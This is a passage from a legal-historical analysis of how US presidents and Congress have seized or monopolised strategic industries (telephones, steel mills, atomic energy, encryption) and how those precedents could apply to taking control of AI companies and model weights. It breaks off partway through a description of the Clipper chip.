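The wartime power over telegraphs and telephones had lapsed, as a later congressional report on restoring it noted. In January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor, Congress added a new version to section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606), alongside older powers over radio. The U.S. Code's *War powers of President* still listed it in April 2026, and the full text is in *Title 47—Telecommunications*. Three subsections of section 706 matter for AI.

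| Subsection | When the president can use it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Priority | During a war in which the United States is engaged | Ordering carriers to put essential communications first |
| (c) Radio | After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency, or to preserve neutrality | Suspending federal radio rules, and closing or using radio stations |
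| (d) Wire | After proclaiming a war or a threat of war involving the United States | Suspending federal wire rules, and closing or using any "facility or station for wire communication" |

Roosevelt invoked these powers on 10 December 1941 in an order on radio stations and priority messages, although JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) wrongly states that no president has ever done so. No president has applied them directly to the internet, according to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*.

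The argument that section 706 covers data centres starts from the broad definition of "wire communication" in the FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934). It includes all facilities, apparatus and services incidental to sending writing, signs or sounds by cable, such as the receipt and delivery of messages. A data centre that runs a chatbot receives a user's text by cable and sends text back. Section 706(d) also covers "any" such facility, whether or not a telephone company owns it. Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat* quotes a 2010 Senate report's interpretation that the section lets the president take over wire communications and shut down a network. On this reading, a president who proclaimed a threat of war could close a data centre or let the Pentagon use it.

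The main argument against this is that a data centre mostly computes and sends messages to support that work, whereas the definition covers facilities that support the sending of messages. This objection is strongest for training, since a company can train a model for months while exchanging little data with the outside world. It is weaker for a service that answers millions of people online. Courts have also grown suspicious when officials suddenly use old statutes for large new purposes, and might well want clearer words from Congress before letting a president take over an AI company.

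*Dakota Central* would give the president only limited support. Matthew Conaty, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, reads the case as giving presidents vast authority to define "war". But Congress had already declared war in 1917, and the only question the Court declined to consider was whether taking the telephones was wise. Judges might likewise decline to consider whether a threat of war was serious enough. But courts do decide what power Congress has granted, which would include whether a data centre is a facility for wire communication.

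The other two subsections offer less power over AI. Priority orders under (a) go to carriers, and an AI developer is not obviously one, though Conaty worries that a president could use such orders to slow data centres. Subsection (c) allows the president to close or use devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, as every computer does, but only if they could serve as navigational aids more than five miles away. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) ranks (c) among the "somewhat less promising" powers over frontier AI.

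Even if read generously, the section would not create a licensing system. The president may suspend or amend the communications regulator's rules, but only in ways the regulator itself could, and the regulator has no general power over AI models. The section is better suited to stopping a service than to directing research. Stopping a service might also cost the government less, because the section provides for compensation when the government uses or controls a facility but not when it closes one. The owner of a closed data centre would probably have to rely on the Takings Clause.

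Ending control could be harder than starting it. Subsection (d) lets Congress end the power early by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber but no presidential signature. In 1983, however, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress generally cannot change legal rights without sending the measure to the president, so Congress would probably need a new law, which the president who had taken control could veto. *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from Rep. Eshoo's office, describes a bill to limit section 706, but the powers remain in force.

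Officials have so far looked to powers other than section 706 for authority over AI. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). A month later, Rep. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) proposed a separate emergency power to shut down AI systems. That power would be largely unnecessary if section 706 clearly allowed such shutdowns.

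## Truman's seizure of the steel mills, 1952

President Harry Truman seized most of the American steel industry in April 1952 without the consent of Congress, which Wilson had when he took over the railways and telephones. Eight weeks later, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), and he had to give the mills back. Judges still usually start from this decision when somebody claims that a president has exceeded his powers.

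### The strike and the seizure

American troops had been fighting in Korea for almost two years, and officials were controlling wages and prices to hold down inflation. The United Steelworkers wanted a raise, but the companies would not offer one unless the government let them charge more for steel. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, and the union postponed its strike while the board worked. In March 1952 the board recommended extra pay and benefits worth about 26 cents an hour. The union accepted, but the companies said they would need to raise prices by $12 a ton to pay for it. Officials secretly offered them $4.50. When the talks collapsed, the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

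At 10:30 the evening before, Truman warned in his *Radio and Television Address to the American People* (1952) that the country had no stockpile of the steel it needed for defence, so a strike would stop the production of shells for Korea. He had ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. Like McAdoo in 1917, Sawyer left the existing managers in place, and told the company presidents to act as operating managers for the United States. The companies could still pay dividends.

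The next morning, Truman promised in his *Special Message to the Congress Reporting on the Situation* to return the mills as soon as possible. Twelve days later, he argued in his *Letter to the President of the Senate Concerning Government Operation* that if Congress passed a law against the seizure, it should also legislate on what to do instead. Congress did neither, although some members called for his impeachment and others introduced bills to cut off money for running the mills. The press was almost unanimously hostile. The New York Daily News ran the headline "Truman Does a Hitler", and the Torrance Herald's *How the Nation's Press Views Government's Seizure of Steel* (1952) reprinted an Indianapolis editorial that called the government a "labor dictatorship".

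According to Howell's theory of unilateral action, Truman should have been fairly safe at this point, because he had acted first and Congress could undo the seizure only by passing a law that he could veto. But the steel companies turned to the courts, and their lawyers reached a judge's home within half an hour of the broadcast.

### The laws Truman passed over

Truman could instead have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to ask a court to forbid the strike for up to 80 days. He disliked the act, which Congress had passed over his veto, and he thought it unfair to use it against a union that had already waited 99 days.

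Section 18 of the Selective Service Act let Truman place compulsory orders with a manufacturer and seize its plant if it failed to fill them. But the government bought tanks and shells rather than steel, so it had placed no such orders with the mills. The Defense Production Act let him condemn property through the courts, but his lawyers called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

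Congress had also refused to give presidents a general power to seize strikebound industries. While it was writing the Taft-Hartley Act, the House rejected an amendment granting that power by more than three to one. Senator Robert Taft explained that he would rather pass an emergency law for a particular strike than create a standing power. Congress had itself authorised seizures on at least sixteen occasions since 1916, by Justice Felix Frankfurter's later count, each time with limits and safeguards.

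### Judge Pine's injunction

The first judge to hear the companies refused to stop the seizure. The case then went to Judge David Pine, who asked the government's lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, whether the Constitution limited the powers of Congress and the courts but not those of the president. Baldridge said yes. His answer did the government's side considerable harm and caused such an outcry that Truman had to disown it.

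On 29 April, Pine ruled against the government in the district court case *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, finding that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress authorised the seizure. The government had cited earlier seizures that nobody had contested, but Pine replied that a series of unchallenged illegal acts could not make later ones lawful (American Bar Association, 2019). The union went on strike at once. An appeals court suspended Pine's injunction by five votes to four, and the workers returned to work. The Supreme Court heard the case on 12 May and ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June.

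### The majority

Justice Hugo Black wrote in the opinion of the Court that a president's power has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government admitted that it was not relying on any act. Black found no authority in the Constitution either. The commander in chief directs the armed forces, he reasoned, but preventing labour disputes from stopping production is a job for legislators. In his view, Truman had in effect made law by setting a policy and telling an official to carry it out. Black had no doubt that Congress could have authorised the same seizure.

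Justice William Douglas joined Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion and also wrote his own. He argued that a seizure takes property, even if it lasts only a week, so the Fifth Amendment obliges the government to pay for it. Because only Congress can raise the revenue, he concluded that only Congress can authorise a seizure, or make one lawful after the president has carried it out. Earlier cases suggested that the government owed compensation only if the official who took the property had legal authority to do so, so victims of an illegal seizure might get nothing. This was one reason the Court ruled at once instead of leaving the companies to sue for damages later.

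Douglas's argument has less practical force today. In 1956 Congress created the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation from which the Treasury pays most court judgments against the government without a new vote. A president who seized an AI company could hope that the fund would pay the compensation. But Douglas's legal point still holds, because a fund for paying judgments does not authorise a seizure.

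### Vinson's dissent and the wartime seizures

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for the three dissenters, thought the majority had ignored the emergency. The armed forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in Korea. Military production used 84 percent of the output of certain alloy steels. Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defence and military aid since the war began, and Vinson argued that the president had a duty to keep those programmes running until Congress could decide what to do. No statute forbade the seizure, and Truman had told Congress he would accept its decision.

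Vinson also cited earlier seizures. Lincoln had seized railway and telegraph lines in the Civil War without a statute. In June 1941, six months before Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt had taken over a strikebound aircraft factory in Inglewood, California. Robert Jackson had defended that seizure as attorney general, but by 1952 he was a justice and voted against Truman. Jackson replied that the Inglewood company had direct contracts with the government, that its owners had more or less consented, and that Congress had authorised seizures of plants that refused government orders.

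Frankfurter reviewed Roosevelt's seizures one by one. Roosevelt made twelve before June 1943, when Congress gave him a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. Existing statutes covered three of the twelve, and six came after Congress had declared war. That left three, all between June and December 1941, as precedents for a president acting without a statute or a declared war, which were too few and too close together to show much of a tradition. Vinson had a stronger argument when he pointed out that Congress had only declined to grant the power in 1947, which is not quite the same as forbidding its use.

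The later wartime seizures show how broadly judges would read a seizure statute once Congress had passed one. In 1944 Roosevelt took over the Chicago properties of Montgomery Ward, a department-store and mail-order company that had defied the War Labor Board, and soldiers carried its chairman out of his office. The government seized more of the company's properties that December. The 1943 law covered facilities equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining", but an appeals court held that it was broad enough to include a retailer. Such readings help explain Howell's finding that the courts overturned none of Roosevelt's takeovers.

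### After the ruling

Truman returned the mills the same afternoon, and the workers walked out a few hours later. On 10 June he put the problem to Congress again in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike* and asked for a law authorising seizure. Both chambers urged him to use the Taft-Hartley Act instead. Within about two weeks of the ruling, factories making tanks and mortar shells had closed or cut their shifts, and in July the Army shut its largest shell plant for lack of steel. The emergency had been real, although it developed more slowly than Truman's advisers had predicted.

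Truman then turned to one of the laws he had chosen not to use. On 12 June officials began ordering steel directly from the mills, so that he could seize them under section 18 if they failed to deliver. By late July newspapers expected him to seize the mills within days. He called the head of U.S. Steel and the union's president to the White House on 24 July, and they settled that afternoon on roughly the terms the board had recommended in March. The threat was not the only cause, since several smaller companies had already given in, but it probably did more to end the dispute than the unlawful seizure had.

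President Eisenhower used the Taft-Hartley Act during the steel strike of 1959. The government sued the union, and Biggs (1959) decided the appeal in *United States of America v. United Steelworkers of America*. The Supreme Court upheld the order to return to work with one dissent, according to *Labor Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review.

### Jackson's three categories

Jackson agreed with Black's result but thought real disputes between presidents and Congress were messier than Black's opinion implied. He suggested that how much power a president has depends on what Congress has done. Judges have since used his scheme far more than Black's reasoning.

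| Category | What Congress has done | The president's power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authorised the action, expressly or by implication | At its greatest | Wilson's takeover of the telephones |
| 2 | Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain, and likely to depend on events | Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court |
| 3 | Shown, expressly or by implication, that it opposes the action | At its lowest | Truman's seizure of the steel mills |

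Jackson put the steel seizure in category 3 because Congress had provided for such situations in three statutes, and Truman had followed none of them. In that category, a president wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot restrict. Jackson saw no such power over American industry. He would give a president great latitude to use force against the outside world, but none to use it at home over a lawful wage dispute.

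### A presidential order to seize an AI company

Suppose that in 2027 a president orders the Secretary of Defense to occupy a leading AI company's data centres and copy the weights of its best model. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. The company sues the next day.

The judge would first look for a statute. Government lawyers might cite section 706 of the Communications Act, which is hard to apply to data centres, or the Defense Production Act, whose power to requisition property Congress let lapse in 1953. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act is still in force and might serve them better, because the Pentagon buys directly from AI companies, whereas it did not buy directly from the steel mills. But the president would have to place a formal order first, and the section covers "articles or materials", which may not include model weights.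 If none of these laws fits, the seizure order falls outside category 1.

The judge would then have to decide whether Congress had ruled out such a seizure or had simply not addressed it. The company would argue for category 3, on the grounds that Congress has written detailed rules for taking industrial property and let one such power expire, and that the president ignored the rules that remain. The president's lawyers would argue for category 2, because Congress has never voted on who may hold the weights of a dangerous model.

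If Congress had recently voted down a power to seize AI systems, the company could strengthen its case considerably by comparing that vote with the one in 1947. A bill that died in committee would be much weaker evidence, since most bills die there. Legislators who want the president to have emergency powers over AI therefore take a risk when they force a vote they expect to lose, because a heavy defeat could leave him with less authority than before.

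In category 3 the president would almost certainly lose. In category 2 the outcome would depend on how grave and sudden the danger was. An AI model that was helping somebody attack the power grid that week would justify a seizure far better than a general fear of falling behind China. The 1952 opinions leave more room for such a case than the six to three vote suggests. Fisher points out in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that only Black and Douglas insisted on specific constitutional or statutory authority. Justice Tom Clark thought that a president could act in a grave emergency for which Congress had laid down no procedure. Justice Harold Burton left open the case of an imminent attack, and Frankfurter left open the case of a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. These three justices and the three dissenters might have formed a majority for a president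 who faced a catastrophe if Congress had never addressed the subject.

Suppose Congress has passed an act allowing the president to take possession of any AI system he certifies as a grave threat to national security. The same order would then fall into category 1. The judge would presume it was valid, and the company would have to show otherwise. It could argue that the act did not cover some of the property, that the president had skipped a required step, or that the order violated the First Amendment. It could not expect a judge to decide whether the threat was serious enough, because the Supreme Court declined to second-guess that kind of judgment when South Dakota challenged Wilson's control of the telephones. Most of the remaining dispute would probably be about money.

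### What the government would have to pay

The Takings Clause assumes that the government may take private property, but requires that the taking be for public use and that the owner receive just compensation. The public use requirement is rarely an obstacle. Douglas wrote that the government could condemn property for any public purpose, including industrial peace, and in 2005 the Supreme Court let a city take homes for private redevelopment. A taking for national defence would easily qualify.

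Just compensation normally means the market value of the property when the government takes it. Courts measure the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, so a company whose seized model proved decisive in a war would have no claim to a share of that military value. Even so, paying the market price of a leading AI company would be a problem for the government.

The government must pay compensation even for a temporary seizure, though less than for a permanent one. In 1943 it took over coal mines to end a strike and ran them for five and a half months. The Pewee Coal Company's managers carried on much as before, so the government argued that it had not really taken anything. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court disagreed and awarded the company $2,241.26, the cost of wage increases that a government board had imposed. Larger claims are possible. In 1949 the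 Court allowed an Omaha laundry, which the Army had occupied for most of the Second World War, to claim for the customers it had lost. An AI company whose users moved to a competitor during a seizure would make the same argument for a far larger sum.

Copying a model's weights is harder to classify, because the company still has its own copy. The nearest precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), which concerned secret data about pesticides that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency. The law let the agency use that data when it assessed rivals' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, because their value depends on keeping others from using them. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on what the law promised when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality, so breaking that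 guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after 1978, because it knew by then that the agency might share it.

Model weights and training methods are also valuable mainly because competitors do not have them. If the government copied a model and kept it secret for its own use, the company could still sell access to everyone else, and its loss might be little more than the fees the government would have paid. If officials passed the weights to a rival, compensation could approach the model's full value.

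*Monsanto* also suggests that Congress could get access to weights more cheaply by requiring companies to hand them over as a condition of selling their models, and by saying in advance what officials may do with them. The Court narrowed this option in 2015, when it held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop they surrendered in order to sell the rest. It distinguished raisins, which are harmless, from the pesticides in *Monsanto*. AI companies would presumably argue that the raisin ruling applies to their models.

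The government may owe nothing if it restricts a business without taking possession. During the Second World War, officials closed gold mines so that the miners would dig more useful metals. In 1958 the Supreme Court held that this was not a taking. Owners can still win compensation for a severe enough restriction, but they seldom do. An AI company that had to delay or shut down a model would probably be no more likely to win it.

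### How far *Youngstown* binds presidents today

Scholars disagree about how much the decision restrains presidents. The historian Maeva Marcus, in *Truman and the Steel Seizure Case* (1977), thought it had revived the principle that presidents are subject to the law. Others suspect Truman lost because he was politically weak. His approval rating had fallen to 22 percent in February 1952. William Rehnquist, who was Jackson's law clerk at the time and later became chief justice, believed public opinion had influenced the Court. A popular president in a declared war might have fared better.

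The law professor Harold Koh argued in 1988 that presidents almost always win in foreign affairs, because they take the initiative, Congress goes along and the courts tolerate the result. *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) is good evidence for his view. To free American hostages in Iran, Presidents Carter and Reagan had agreed to suspend private lawsuits against that country. The Supreme Court acknowledged that no statute specifically allowed the suspension but upheld it, partly because related statutes and a long history of similar settlements implied that Congress approved. Rehnquist's opinion for the Court applied Jackson's categories. Judges who want to uphold a president's action can often find enough implied consent to move it out of category 3.

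By contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) would make it harder for a president to seize AI companies under a statute written for steel or telephones. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law on economic emergencies that lets presidents "regulate" imports. Six justices held that this did not include the power to impose tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). They were unwilling to read such a large power into a general word.

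However, the tariff ruling may not reach as far as it seems to. An article in Lawfare stresses that the government had conceded that presidents have no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. No administration would concede that it lacks inherent power to respond to a threat to national security. The article also lists civilian export controls, which officials have already used against Anthropic, among the powers that one justice's reasoning might expose to challenge. Dreeben (2026), in *Constitutional Duels in the Court's Rejection of Trump's Tariffs*, finds that the justices agree that Congress should lead on some subjects but not on which ones, and notes that new tariff schemes soon followed. In any case, a company cannot count on a separation-of-powers argument, since one failed in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon the same year.

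*Youngstown* is probably a strong barrier to seizing an AI company without a statute, but a much weaker one when the president can cite a law that roughly fits. It also protects software less well than steel mills, because software can be copied before a court rules. Truman held the mills for eight weeks, and the tariffs stayed in force for about a year while the courts considered them, but the government could copy a model's weights on the first afternoon of a seizure. A judge could later order officials to delete every copy, but the company would have trouble checking that they had done so.

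## The government monopoly on atomic energy, 1946–1954

The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) made the federal government the only lawful owner of the material that goes into atomic bombs, and of nearly every plant that could make it. Probably no other American law has come closer to nationalising a new technology. Congress passed it in peacetime by the ordinary procedure, and President Truman signed it. It went much further than his seizure of the steel mills six years later, which he ordered without a statute.

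The government monopoly on atomic energy came from the 1946 Act, which made private production of bomb material illegal. The Manhattan Project was the Army's earlier, wartime programme to build the first bombs. People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" often conflate the two. Congress could fund an AI version of the project without stopping anyone else from training models. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project that absorbs the leading labs would need something like both the programme and the monopoly.

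### Military or civilian control

Two War Department lawyers drafted the first bill, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945. It proposed a part-time commission with sweeping powers over atomic energy and a full-time administrator who could be a serving officer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified in favour of it with two of the project's senior science administrators. They argued that only government control could prevent misuse, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme.

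Many of the project's scientists revolted against the bill. They feared that a general would become administrator and dominate the commissioners, and they disliked the penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine (roughly $150,000 today, by Garisto's estimate) for breaching secrecy. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some thought nationalising atomic research at all would be a fatal error. Republican Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support for it.

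Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, then chaired a special committee on atomic energy and introduced a substitute bill in December 1945. Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak and it gave the military too small a role. Truman took McMahon's side in a letter of 1 February 1946 (Truman Library, 1946). He wanted an all-civilian commission, and thought the disadvantages of a government monopoly were "small compared to the danger" of letting anyone else own or produce fissionable materials. Groves also supported a government monopoly, but disagreed with Truman about which part of the government should hold it.

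Two weeks after Truman's letter, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Groves told McMahon's committee that a British physicist had passed on information about the project. Conservatives on the committee toughened the bill. A section headed "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". Vandenberg added a Military Liaison Committee, which could take its objections to the secretaries of War and the Navy, and through them to the president.

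TIME reported that the Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June after little more than two hours of debate. Nobody filibustered it, though ending a filibuster then required two-thirds of the senators voting. The House approved its own version on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. That version put one military representative on the commission, but TIME reported that the House gave up this provision in negotiations with the Senate. Truman signed the Act on 1 August, less than a year after Hiroshima.

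### What the 1946 Act did

The Act created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians and gave it ownership of all fissionable material in the country, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The Commission also owned every plant that produced such material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell or move the mined ore.

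The Act barred patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons. It revoked existing patents of that kind and promised their owners just compensation. Anyone who made such an invention had to describe it to the Commission, normally within 60 days, unless they had already applied for a patent.

The rules on information were more unusual. The Act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, except what the Commission decided could safely be published. Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data needs no such decision, a doctrine lawyers call "born secret". A physicist with no government job who worked out a bomb design at home would therefore have created restricted data. Anyone who disclosed such data with reason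 to believe it would help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, the same maximum the scientists had opposed in the first bill. Anyone who did so with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if a jury recommended it.

The government owned the plants but mostly left companies and universities to run them. Union Carbide operated the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, General Electric the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, and the University of California the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, a history of nuclear regulation, write that the Commission had no workable alternative, because hiring the scientists and engineers directly would have caused great delay. As with the railways in 1917, the government made up for its lack of staff by relying on its contractors'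 existing employees.

Congress also kept oversight of atomic energy through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled all atomic legislation and which the Commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". Each chamber supplied nine members, no more than five of them from the same party.

### Why the bill met so little resistance

Veto points protect the status quo, which in 1946 was a government monopoly. The Army had built the plants, owned the plutonium and classified the research. A senator who blocked every bill would have kept Groves and the Army in charge for longer, without opening the field to private companies. The same veto points favour AI companies, because they stay in charge if the government does nothing.

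The government also had few owners to compensate. The Act promised just compensation for fissionable material, ore and patents, but little of this was in private hands. The companies with experience in the field worked for the government under contract and could expect to continue. In 1918, by contrast, Congress had argued mainly about how much to pay for the use of the railways.

Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger of atomic weapons clear. The Navy and Army exploded two more bombs at Bikini atoll in July 1946, and the House voted on the Atomic Energy Act between the two tests. Arrests in Canada had also persuaded many legislators that spies were trying to steal the secret of the bomb.

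Democrats held 244 seats in the House and 57 in the Senate, according to ProQuest's *79th Congress*, but they did not have to force the Act through. Mazuzan and Walker find it ironic that some of its champions were among the most conservative politicians in Congress and had fought big government throughout their careers. In 1919, by contrast, accusations of Bolshevism had helped defeat public ownership of the railways. Ideology seems to be a much weaker barrier to nationalisation when the technology is a weapon, although conservatives in 1946 also had no private atomic industry to defend.

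### Why the 1954 Act let companies in

The monopoly on civilian uses lasted eight years. David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, attacked it in a magazine soon after he resigned in 1950, writing that "no Soviet industrial monopoly is more completely owned by the state". That summer an executive of the chemical company Monsanto proposed that the company build atomic power plants at its own expense, selling the electricity to customers and the plutonium to the government. From 1951 the Commission let groups of companies study its secret reactor data. At hearings in June 1953, more than fifty witnesses testified to the Joint Committee about private atomic power.

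A prototype submarine reactor had generated power in May 1953, which showed that the technology worked. The argument for developing civilian reactors quickly was mainly about foreign rivals. Experts did not expect the United States to need atomic electricity for a generation, but Britain was making progress, and officials feared that other countries would drift towards the Soviet Union if the Soviets built civilian reactors first. The Soviet bomb test of 1949 had also shown that secrecy could not preserve the American monopoly on the weapon. President Eisenhower, whose Republican administration favoured business, told Congress in February 1954 that private industry would make progress at the least public cost.

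Under the 1954 Act, companies could own and run reactors if they had a federal licence. The government kept title to the nuclear materials because the Joint Committee thought legislators would never let companies own enough to make weapons, as TIME's *What It Proposes* explained while the bill was before Congress. For five years, holders of certain atomic patents had to license them to others, so that the Commission's old contractors could not dominate the industry. The committee's lawyer took the licensing provisions almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934, which also contains the president's wartime powers over telephones and radio.

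The House passed the bill to end the monopoly by 231 votes to 154, and the Senate by 57 to 28. Almost twice as many representatives opposed it as had voted against creating the monopoly. Some legislators complained that private companies would now monopolise atomic power and shut out publicly owned utilities. Their objections fit the theory of veto points rather well, because government ownership had become the status quo and acquired defenders.

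Control of reactors therefore moved from full government ownership to licensing, from step 5 to step 3 on the scale of control set out earlier. Private companies wanted access but were not ready to pay the full cost. The government funded the reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, the first large American atomic power station, and in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability for accidents. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (U.S. Congress, 1954) is still in force in amended form, as is the category of restricted data.

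### The hydrogen bomb article

The government tested its power over restricted data against the press in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, spent six months working out how a hydrogen bomb works. He read public sources, toured weapons plants with official permission and interviewed employees, but never had authorised access to classified documents. The editors of his magazine, *The Progressive*, wanted to show that official secrecy stifled debate without protecting anybody. They sent his draft article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that it contained restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued.

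On 26 March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) ordered the magazine not to publish the technical passages. He began from the heavy presumption against prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the Pentagon Papers were historical, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no statute like the Atomic Energy Act had covered them.

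The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the main design concepts in the article had never appeared in public. Warren believed him over a physicist for the defence, who swore that any competent physicist could derive them from an encyclopedia article. Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article could help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He based his decision on a "disparity of risk". A later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

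This argument could justify suppressing almost any speech that carried a small chance of catastrophe, if the judge considered only how bad the catastrophe would be. Warren wrote that the harm would be immediate, but a country using the article would still have needed years, factories and a team of scientists. A judge who took "immediate" literally could easily have ruled for the magazine.

The order lasted about six months. A researcher found reports on bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, but the government said it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren refused to lift the order. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by an amateur enthusiast that described much the same design. The government abandoned the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*,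 1979). *The Progressive* published the article in November.

The appeal court therefore never decided whether Congress can require secrecy for information that a private citizen works out from public sources. It also did not rule on the government's late argument that the First Amendment does not protect technical data. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says that Warren's opinion still provides precedent, but a trial judge's ruling binds no other court. The case also showed a practical weakness of secrecy law, because the government revealed by suing that Morland's design was roughly right.

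### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, comparing advanced chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science. They concede that classifying research would be a prior restraint, so the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Warren's opinion would help the government, but the danger of misaligned AI is more disputed than that of a hydrogen bomb. Restrictions on releasing models would also raise the question of whether software counts as speech, which courts have not settled.

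The comparison of chips with fissile material is the most persuasive part of the analogy. Both are physical, scarce and hard to make, so officials can count them more easily than they can police ideas. Congress could copy the rule on uranium ore by leaving chipmakers in private hands and licensing large transfers of chips. It could also copy the exemption for small research plants by controlling only data centres above a certain size. But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI. Congress would have to keep lowering the size threshold, and the controls would gradually cover more companies with no connection to dangerous research.

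The analogy is weakest on ownership. The government built the atomic plants itself and only had to keep them, but private investors paid for the AI industry, so a takeover would mean compensating owners on a scale Congress did not have to consider in 1946.

Knowledge of AI is also much more widespread than knowledge of the atomic bomb was in 1946. Nearly everyone who knew how to build a bomb then had worked under Army security, yet the Soviet Union tested one in 1949 with help from spies. The secrecy rules also cut off Britain and Canada, which had helped with the Manhattan Project, and Britain developed its own bomb. By Cheng and Katzke's count in 2024, frontier AI already employed tens of thousands of people. Researchers have published many of its basic methods, and anybody can download some capable models. Classification could not make this knowledge secret again, but it might work better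 for new discoveries, since AI companies already try to keep their latest methods from competitors.

Commercial use would make a government monopoly on AI harder to create and to keep. Nobody was selling atomic power in 1946, so the Act took no product away from anyone. By 1954, the prospect of a market had helped end the civilian monopoly. AI companies already have paying customers, who would object if a model they relied on became government property. Congress could try to monopolise frontier training but allow ordinary use, much as the 1946 Act let hospitals and researchers have radioactive materials. But the same model can often write a company's software and look for ways to attack its network, so ordinary uses are hard to separate from dangerous ones.

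The government relied on only a handful of atomic contractors, and there are similarly few leading AI companies. But the contractors lived on government fees and had no business of their own to protect, while each AI company has shareholders, large suppliers and a good reason to lobby against a takeover, which weakens the analogy. Even the atomic industry became effective at lobbying once it had something to gain. Businessmen, scientists and engineers founded a trade body, the Atomic Industrial Forum, in the spring of 1953, and Congress changed the law in the summer of 1954.

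For most of today's AI industry, the 1954 Act is a better model than the 1946 Act, because it let private companies operate under licence while the government kept control of the most dangerous material. A government monopoly like that of 1946 is more plausible for a system the government builds itself. If a military laboratory trained a model that no company could match, and a frightening demonstration made its power obvious, Congress could reserve that kind of system for the state without taking much from anyone. Congress would have to act before companies caught up, which might take only a few months.

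## Government attempts to control encryption, 1993–2016

The government could monopolise atomic energy partly because plutonium is scarce and hard to make. Encryption, which scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it, needs only mathematics and a computer. Governments dominated the field until the 1970s, when academics began to publish strong methods. Between 1993 and 2016, American officials tried to preserve their ability to read what they intercepted. They used federal purchasing, export licences and a court order, but never tried to own the companies involved. The disputes produced much of the law on whether software is speech, which would affect how far Congress could go in licensing AI models.

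### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to scramble phone calls. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would hold a copy of every chip's key. The university wiki *Clipper Chip* describes the main parts of the system, which worked like this:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret key. Two federal agencies each stored one part of that key, and neither part was any use alone.
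2. When two people made a call, their phones agreed on a temporary key and used it to scramble the conversation.
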